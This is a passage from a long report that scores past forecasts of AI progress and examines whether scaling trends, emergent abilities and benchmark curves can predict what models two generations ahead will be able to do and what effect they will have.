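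Forecasting an unreleased model is harder than the judge's task in this experiment, because the judge could read the target model's own work. The experiment measures how quickly reference models go out of date, which matters most to anyone who relies on a trigger. An agency that judges new models by comparing them with old ones should probably renew its reference models every six months.

The worst short-range errors came from a change in the kind of model. In early 2025, models that reason at length before answering replaced many that didn't. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Their average squared error was 6.20 for those five and 0.24 for the three other models from the same half-year, so the typical error was about five times as large at the same distance. Forecasting only the next model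 wouldn't have prevented these errors, and removing the reasoning text from the solutions only about halved the squared error.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently become good forecasters, so they might be able to see further ahead than people can. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI forecasters had probably reached parity with skilled people on its ForecastBench test. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity here means the difference is too small to detect statistically. It also warns that recent tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

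Much of this success is on questions that resolve soon. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and the contest's questions had all resolved by that month. The article also describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that the best human forecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead. Even 300 days is less than one recent model generation.

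Farmer and Lafond's formula gives some idea of what better forecasting could achieve. In the quarterly example, a forecaster who knew the rate of progress exactly would reduce the typical error by about 13% one year ahead and 23% two years ahead. The remaining error comes from future shocks, so an AI could reduce it further only by foreseeing some of them, for instance by finding evidence that a data centre is delayed before others notice.

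Nobody knows how many such shocks are foreseeable. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenue, which could mean little room for improvement remains. It counters that sports leagues deliberately keep their results uncertain, and gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will far surpass the best people.

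AI progress may be especially hard to forecast. Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. He also reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions. What GPT-8 will be able to do is partly a conditional question, because it depends on GPT-7. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

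An AI will readily answer questions about the distant future. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asks one how likely it is that the rate of colds will halve by 2040, but nobody can score the answer for more than a decade. Testing an AI on past events is quicker. Some companies give their forecasters only the information available at an earlier date, then compare the forecasts with what happened. In principle, they could ask about AI progress 13 and 26 months after the same date and measure directly how much less accurate the forecasts are for the second generation than for the first. They would have to make sure the AI hadn't already learned the answers in training.

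## How past forecasts turned out

Hardly anyone has asked the same people to forecast the same abilities one and two model generations ahead. Most of the record comes from surveys, blog posts and scenarios that covered different questions at different times.

The most detailed results for forecasts one year ahead come from a survey that AI Digest ran around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of the survey's 421 respondents with what had happened by the end of 2025. In early 2025, a researcher at Epoch AI published a separate forecast for the end of that year. That August, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, the computer scientist Cal Newport took the new model as a sign that progress might be levelling off, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*

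The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies have warned about. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored his own and other people's forecasts. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most people expected progress to be slower than it was.

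Other forecasts looked further ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. Cleo Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) sorts the 2021 forecast's claims into hits and misses. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) predicted small gains all the way to GPT-6. AI researchers also answered surveys in 2016, 2022 and December 2024 about milestones up to decades away. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the first two surveys.

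FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and LiveCodeBench Pro has competitive programming problems.

| Forecaster | Made | Distance | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI researcher | Early 2025 | 10 months | 75% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | 34 points too high |
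| Epoch AI researcher | Early 2025 | 10 months | 90% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 9 points too high |
| AI Digest survey | Around end of 2024 | 12 months | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| AI Digest survey | Around end of 2024 | 12 months | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| AI Digest survey | Around end of 2024 | 12 months | 62% on Cybench | 82% | 20 points too low |
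| AI Digest survey | Around end of 2024 | 12 months | $16 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Newport | August 2025 | No date given | AI may stay about this good for a while | GPT-6 Astra scored 16 ECI points above GPT-5 after 13 months | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | About 14 months | China centralises its AI companies by mid-2026 | They still compete | Too fast |
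| Todd | From August 2025 | Up to 16 months | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | At least 62 points too low |
| Todd | From August 2025 | Up to 16 months | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | At least 30 points too low |
| Most LEAP forecasters | From August 2025 | Up to 16 months | 80% task time horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | 8 months too late |
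| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 17 months | Largest AI company has $38 billion annualised revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion | 42% too low |
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | 18 months | Only subtle gains through GPT-6 | 16 ECI points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | Too slow |
| Todd | March 2025 | 21 months | Six or seven estimates of capabilities at end of 2026 | About three on track | The rest too slow |
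| 2022 researcher survey | Summer 2022 | 3 years | AI writes a high-school history essay by 2025 | 2023 | 2 years too late |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Up to 5 years | Big surge in AI propaganda | Smaller than he feared | Too fast |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | 5 years | 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Held up | None |
| 2016 researcher survey | 2016 | 7 years | AI writes a high-school history essay by 2023 | 2023 | None |
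| December 2024 researcher survey | December 2024 | 29 years | AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 | About 28 years too late |

### Forecasts about a year ahead

The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmark scores well. Besides their near-perfect FrontierMath forecast, they predicted 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and the best model scored 1.13. They did worst on Cybench, where some of them expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

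The accuracy of the survey's FrontierMath forecasts depended on one announcement. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered in the weeks before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. This supports the case for waiting for the next model, since a single result improved the forecasts more than reasoning had.

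The Epoch AI researcher had seen o3 too, and still overshot. The forecast started from an expected tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. If better algorithms double efficiency every five months, that increase is worth about 17 months of algorithmic progress. Another ten months of actual algorithmic progress would bring the total to more than two years' worth by December. The argument was reasonable, but the researcher predicted a FrontierMath score of 75% and the real figure was 40.7%. By Todd's account, models had reached 94% by September 2026, so they must have passed 75% at most nine months late, a fairly small error in time despite the large gap in percentage points.

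The same researcher doubted that another two years of progress would give models "meaningful agency" or let them stay coherent over long tasks. That period ends in early 2027 and spans almost two generations at the recent pace. The evidence so far is mixed. METR's 80% task time horizon passed three hours in April 2026, but none of the six models that Epoch staff later tried on their own work met the standard for an employee.

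Revenue was harder to predict than benchmark scores. About 40% of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total by December was about $6.4 billion, and the median forecast of 3.4-fold growth would have given about $22 billion from that starting point. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, because the companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

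The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models during 2025: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Three events are too few to judge their calibration, but the respondents found dangerous capabilities harder to predict than test scores.

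### Forecasts made after GPT-5

Newport based his argument on how companies were improving their models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were much better than their predecessors mainly because OpenAI trained larger models on more text. When the gains from that approach shrank, companies put more effort into refining trained models for particular kinds of task. Newport expected this to improve products gradually, without further large leaps, and told readers they could safely ignore the more extreme claims for now.

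He posed his forecast as a question and gave no date, so nobody can measure the error exactly. But the best models kept improving quickly, and the best FrontierMath score more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026. His forecast shows a danger in reasoning from the latest model alone. GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4, but it disappointed many users partly because they compared it with the models released just before it.

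Todd expected much faster progress than Newport but still underestimated it on several measures. He judges that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and that two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. He did better on METR's 80% task time horizon, predicting about six hours by the end of 2026 when most others predicted three. His median revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too high. Todd graded himself, but he reports his misses as prominently as his successes.

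Todd blames some of his errors on how he read low benchmark scores. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

The FrontierMath forecasts also show that distance wasn't the main source of error. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest respondents predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025. At least eight months later, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most LEAP forecasters. The panel expected a lower score at a later date, despite having more information. The AI Digest respondents were mostly junior people who already expected rapid progress, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That outlook helped them more on this question than the extra evidence helped the panel.

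### *AI 2027* against the calendar

The *AI 2027* team gave figures for many events in its scenario, which makes it easier to score than most forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the same team at the AI Futures Project, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October 2025, more slowly than the team had predicted.

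The forecasters' grade for METR's task time horizon depends on which of their forecasts they use. The 80% task time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. But the graph they published at the time contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph. At that pace, a time horizon shown 26 months out on the graph would take about 39 months to reach.

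By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, far more than the $38 billion that *AI 2027* forecast for the largest AI company. According to Todd, events as a whole have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed. If that pace held, an event that the scenario placed 13 months ahead would arrive one to six months late, and one placed 26 months ahead would arrive three to 11 months late. An agency that used the scenario to decide when to start an 18-month project would have started somewhat early, which is usually less harmful than starting late when the threat is serious.

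Todd also points out that the scenario follows the authors' modal forecast, not their median. The mode is the most likely date, while the median is the date by which an event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030. If the event happens in 2029, a reader who took 2027 as the central estimate would think the forecast was too early, even though the event came before the forecaster's median. When the possible delays are longer than the possible accelerations, events should usually happen later than in a scenario written around the mode.

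*AI 2027* has so far been least accurate about politics. It had China bringing its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

### A forecast about GPT-6

Ruthenis came closest to forecasting capabilities two model generations ahead. When he wrote *A Bear Case* in March 2025, GPT-4 was still OpenAI's latest numbered flagship, so GPT-6 was two generations away. It came out 18 months later. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and he expected the pattern to continue with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.

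The ECI scores count against his forecast, but he had dismissed that kind of evidence in advance by predicting "meaningless benchmark jumps". He also took GPT-6 to mean a model trained with about 10,000 times more computing power, which he thought companies might reach by 2029, so the model OpenAI released under that name in 2026 may not be the one he had in mind. A forecast two generations ahead can be very hard to score if its author doesn't say what would count as a large gain.

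Ruthenis doubted that longer chains of reasoning would lead to AI "solving" mathematics, but wrote that if that happened, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. The mathematical results of 2026 fall short of that, but come much closer than he expected.

He was too optimistic about how soon models would beat FrontierMath. He mostly expected it to happen by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years, and the best score by then was 40.7%. He also expected less to follow from beating the benchmark. His broader prediction, that language models will still be just useful tools in the 2030s, can't be checked for several years.

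### The mathematics problem that nobody expected AI to solve so soon

The largest error in the table comes from the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each Millennium Prize Problem.

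OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems on 8 September, 21 months after the survey. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the company said an internal AI system had proved that they can break down in a finite time. It published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved but notes a controversy around the result. When Todd wrote on 24 October, the result still had no formal validation, and he thought validation might take several years.

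The status of the Navier–Stokes problem was still unsettled in late November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says it was solved in September. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* counts the Poincaré conjecture, which a mathematician proved without AI, as the only Millennium problem solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and some of the numerical evidence had not been released.

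The same day, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof the next day. One of the Hindustan Times articles reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, but the International Business Times account is probably right because it names the groups that did and describes their checks. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

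Scoring the survey means choosing between two solutions. OpenAI attributes one to AI alone, but that solution is less certain. The other has passed independent checks, but a mathematician chose the approach. If either counts, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

Other forecasters came closer. At the start of 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI announced its solution about 20 months later, so he was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt was one of the few others to predict such a result, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction pure fantasy. Todd himself gave such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

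Forecasters then failed to foresee a second breakthrough that was only months away. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI, and the Riemann proof came in November. They had just seen a new ability but didn't expect more of it so soon, though one miss at 10% doesn't show that they were badly calibrated.

### Technical and political claims

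*What 2026 Looks Like* is the longest-range forecast in the table that was detailed enough to check claim by claim. Kokotajlo wrote it in 2021, when GPT-3 was the newest numbered flagship, so it reaches three generations ahead. He predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then work as agents. He also predicted that AI would earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10^25 calculations. Nardo, who reviewed the forecast, counts all of these predictions as mostly right.

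Kokotajlo's predictions about society did much worse. He expected a large surge in AI propaganda, AI systems that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into ideological blocs with their own technology. By Nardo's account, the blocs never appeared, and Kokotajlo has since said that he overestimated propaganda and persuasion.

Nardo thinks forecasters did well on technical questions because they took trend charts seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. No chart shows how a political party will react to AI. The AI Digest survey fits this explanation. Its respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

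An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in an older Metaculus forecasting tournament. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic effects.

But revenue doesn't fit neatly into Nardo's division. It depends on customers as well as technology, and most forecasters underestimated it. Some forecasts about society were right. Todd and most of the other forecasters he reviewed correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters seem to have done worst when they predicted a dramatic change in public behaviour without a measured trend to support it.

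Nardo adds that *AI 2027* was less precise than *What 2026 Looks Like*, even though a team spent months on it and looked only about two years ahead. *What 2026 Looks Like* described a single future, while *AI 2027* has two endings and wide date ranges. Nardo takes this as evidence that the course of AI now depends more on politics, which is harder to predict. The authors may instead have become more careful about how much they claimed to know.

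### What the record leaves out

Most famous forecasts are famous because they came true. If 200 people each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 11 of them would get at least eight right, and readers might remember only those 11. Kokotajlo's predictions were far more specific than coin tosses, so luck is unlikely to explain them all. *AI 2027* is only one test, but it is a fairer one than the 2021 story because he was already well known when he wrote it and many people were waiting to check it. It has done reasonably well so far on technical questions.

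Scoring forecasts early creates a different bias. Suppose someone predicts an event for 2030. If it happens in 2026, the forecast was clearly too slow, but if it won't happen until 2040, nobody can show in 2026 that the forecast was too fast. A review of forecasts that aren't yet due will therefore find more that were too slow, even if the forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction.

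In 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and by Alexander's count six came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue. When other researchers answered the same questions in 2022, nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. But Alexander did the scoring in 2023, and the earliest median date in the second survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. His stronger evidence that the forecasts were too late is that eight of the 32 milestones happened before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three would happen that early, even after all 32 had been reached.

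The same bias affects Todd's review, because he wrote it more than two months before his forecasts for the end of 2026 were due. His estimate of $225 billion in revenue could still miss in the other direction. Other forecasts are not due for years. Two predictions from 2023, for example, were that by 2030 language models would prove theorems better than most professional mathematicians, but would need people to reset or steer them every few working days. The first now looks likely to come true early, and the second could still prove wrong in either direction.

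Small differences in a question can matter more than how far ahead the forecast is. Researchers gave different dates for machines that can do every task and for the full automation of labour. The gap between those dates was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 69 years in the survey that Sarma and colleagues describe.

LEAP's question about Millennium problems shows how this can distort a score. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030, and the median expert gave 60% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only 2% for 2027. The Clay Institute has to recognise the solution, and its rules don't allow that until at least two years after publication. Even a correct proof published in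 September 2026 couldn't qualify before September 2028. Mayland's 2% will probably score very well, although an AI may have solved the problem more than a year before his deadline. If Todd's 7% was a forecast for the same question, it will score well too, though he calls it "woefully off".

In November 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%. The question did not cover when the problem would be solved, so someone could agree with that estimate and still expect any solution to take decades.

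### Whether near forecasts did better

A few forecasters predicted the same quantity at two different times, and in both cases below the later forecast was more accurate. *AI 2027* underestimated the leading company's revenue by 10% about eight months ahead and by 42% 17 months ahead. In 2016, researchers' median estimate for when AI would prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. If the results of 2026 count as such proofs, the error fell from 40 years to 11.

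For the history essay in the table, however, the researchers surveyed in 2016 got the year exactly right from seven years away, while those surveyed in 2022 were two years out. The 2022 group did even worse on five milestones that it expected to take between four and ten years, since ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey closed. Alexander suggests that people tend to give an answer that sounds right for a problem of medium difficulty, such as "about six years", no matter when they are asked. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Such a habit can make a distant forecast more accurate than a near one by luck.

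Todd also made forecasts over two time horizons, though not on identical questions. About three of his six or seven estimates made 21 months ahead were on track, compared with three of five made up to 16 months ahead. The gap is too small to mean anything with so few forecasts.

Differences between forecasters were often larger than any effect of how far ahead they were forecasting. The median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24% among answers given before o3 and 40% across the whole survey, while the Epoch AI researcher predicted 75%. Expertise doesn't reliably identify the best forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate by mid-2025 on 38 questions from 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Todd found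 that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better.

Forecasts of benchmark results were usually more accurate in the near term than further ahead, but forecasts beyond the next model were not all guesswork. Some technical forecasts made 17 to 21 months ahead were roughly right, though many predicted progress that was too slow. Very few precise forecasts made 26 months ahead have come due, so the record is too thin to measure how much accuracy falls for the second generation.

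## Whether trends show what future systems can do, and whether they will last

Forecasters have done best when they had a measured trend to follow. But a hospital or a school can't learn from a trend in ECI scores alone what GPT-8 will be able to do for it. A forecaster also has to work out which abilities a predicted score implies, and to assume that whatever raised scores in the past will keep raising them for about two more years.

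### Average error and single skills

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final training error by fitting a scaling law to smaller models and extending the curve. None of those models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, according to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023).

Skills were harder to predict. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a test called HumanEval, but only for a subset of them. This kind of forecast needs several smaller models that solve a problem at least occasionally, because there is no trend to extend if they all fail every time.

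In another test, Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did very well, so a forecaster who had extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's training error is easier to predict than its individual skills. They compare this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Training error is an average over a huge variety of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of it.

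Suppose arithmetic accounts for one in every 100,000 words of the test text, and a model goes from getting no arithmetic right to getting nearly all of it right. If its error on those words falls from 5 to 0.1, its average error falls by only about 0.00005, which is too small to see on a chart where the average is around 2.

Ganguli and colleagues give two examples of performance rising sharply with model size. No version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) could add three-digit numbers correctly even 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. Small versions of DeepMind's Gopher model scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, while the full model scored 60%. Someone who had tested only the small versions might have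 concluded that language models couldn't do either task.

Some abilities don't appear on any chart because nobody has tested for them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject. A company that can miss abilities in a model it has already released will probably miss some when forecasting a model two generations away.

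### How steady gains can look sudden

Part of the surprise comes from how people keep score. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get every step right, and its chance of success is the same at each step. Its chance of completing the task is then

success = p^20

where p is the chance of getting one step right. If p is 0.8, the model completes the task about 1% of the time. At 0.95 it succeeds about 36% of the time, and at 0.99 about 82%. The error rate per step has fallen from 20% to 5% to 1%, which is a fairly regular decline, but someone who sees only completed tasks sees a model that was useless and then suddenly became good.

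Forecasters can predict the jump if they measure errors per step and know that these fall by a factor of four or five with each new model. The same arithmetic explains why the task time horizon can keep doubling. A model that makes errors on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If its error rate halves, it has an even chance of completing one of about 138 steps.

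But forecasts of whole-task success are very sensitive to small mistakes in p when the success rate is in the middle of the range. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.99 and it turns out to be 0.97, the model completes 54% of 20-step tasks instead of 82%. In real tasks, steps also differ in difficulty, and a model may notice and correct its errors. A model that fails on 20% of steps but repairs half of those failures gets 90% of steps right, so it completes about 12% of 20-step tasks instead of 1%. A model that learns to check its work can therefore improve a lot without making fewer initial errors, and a forecast based only on first attempts would miss this.

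### Whether some abilities really do appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They conclude that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a forecast two generations ahead could predict the ECI accurately and still omit the abilities that matter most.

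Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were a mirage. As in the 20-step calculation, a model's chance of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly while its score stays near zero and then shoots up, because the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. When they plotted results with measures that give partial credit, they found mostly smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and his colleagues still allowed for some genuine jumps. It also reports sudden changes in several smooth measures at once during the training of a small model, which scoring alone can't easily explain.

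*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the mirage argument on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. The researchers scored partly trained models on ordinary accuracy and on two measures that gave credit for the probability a model assigned to the right answer. Scores on all three measures improved only after the model's average training error fell below a certain value.

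A threshold like that could help forecasters because they can predict average error well. Once they know the error at which an ability appears, they can estimate when future models will reach it. However, they usually learn the threshold only when a model crosses it, which is too late to predict the ability's first appearance.

Chance also affects how a trend looks. Before training, a developer sets a model's internal values at random. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums well and one that mostly couldn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could have seen either a smooth improvement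 or a sudden jump, depending on which group each model fell into.

The researchers found the same split in two small language models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They randomly reset part of each model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that included MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions of the smaller model scored near zero because they never learned to give a multiple-choice answer, while others scored 25% or more. All 80 versions of the larger model scored around 25% or better. The smaller model's scores still split under a measure that gives partial credit.

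*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes a possible mechanism. The researchers trained a small model at five sizes, with ten random starts for each size, and tested, among other things, whether it could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned earlier on average. A model typically assigned almost no probability to the right answer, and then that probability jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came when the model learned which earlier words to draw on, known as its attention patterns. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns from after the jump into the copy saved before it, the earlier copy gained most of the skill.

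These experiments suggest that some jumps are real but that the chance of a jump rises smoothly with model size. This can make it easier to forecast two generations ahead than one. If the next flagship model has a 50% chance of learning some skill and the one after it has a 95% chance, a forecaster can only guess about the first but can be fairly confident about the second.

It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models. GPT-3 had more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest model that Baherwani and colleagues tested, and companies can't afford to train hundreds of flagship models to estimate the odds. The October 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

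### Forecasts for particular tests

Even without sudden jumps, scores on individual tests often stray from a simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They report that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

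Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast partly because the forecaster has to predict the probability a model gives each wrong answer, as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 30% chance. It chooses correctly if it gives the other three options 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrongly if it gives one of them 45%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) offers this explanation.

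Some newer results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts test scores directly from a training budget, and reports predictable results on several popular benchmarks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on families of models it hadn't seen. But it needs a record of a model's accuracy so far, so it is of little use for forecasting GPT-8 before its training begins.

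Forecasts across time come closest to what planners need. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that the best models reach with a given amount of training computation. They defined this as the score that 98% of comparable models don't exceed, so that a few outliers wouldn't distort it. They fitted a curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

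In mathematics, however, the best score for a given amount of computation kept rising, so the old curve was too low for new models. The researchers warn that a new kind of training method could raise this limit on other benchmarks in the same way.

Most of the periods lasted only three months, and the researchers checked each curve only for amounts of computation that the earlier models had covered. Their results therefore support forecasts of ordinary models over the next few months, but give much less support to a forecast 26 months ahead for a model trained with far more computation than any today.

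*Small-Scale Experiments*, an overview from August 2026, describes the results of forecasting capabilities as mixed. Better scoring removes some of the irregularity in the trends, but not all. The overview's most hopeful finding is that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when their average error is the same, even if they differ in size and design. Companies change their training data from one generation to the next, so even this pattern may not hold two generations ahead.

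It is more practical for planners to forecast broad groups of tasks than single skills, and to put wide ranges on the few skills that matter. For example, a finance department can reasonably expect future models to be better at spreadsheets, but it shouldn't rely on them being able, by a certain month, to reconcile its particular accounts without help.

### From ability to effect

An accurate forecast of what a model can do may not predict what happens when people use it. The writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right, so he finds it more puzzling that he sees so little economic growth, job loss or change in daily life.

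Software is a good place to look for AI's effects, because AI is good at programming and programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases had risen by only 30%.

The two figures can both be right because writing code is only part of making software. People also have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to accept it. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls by about 21%, so a team can release about 27% more. This is only an illustration, since activity isn't the same as speed.

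If coding is a third of the work and the other two thirds never get faster, even instant coding would raise releases by only 50%. Further progress in programming would then have little effect on output, while a modest improvement in testing or review could have a large one. So a planner forecasting effects two generations ahead should first find the slowest part of the work, then ask whether models are likely to get better at it. Organisations also have to change how they work, which doesn't happen automatically when a new model arrives.

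### What has driven the trend

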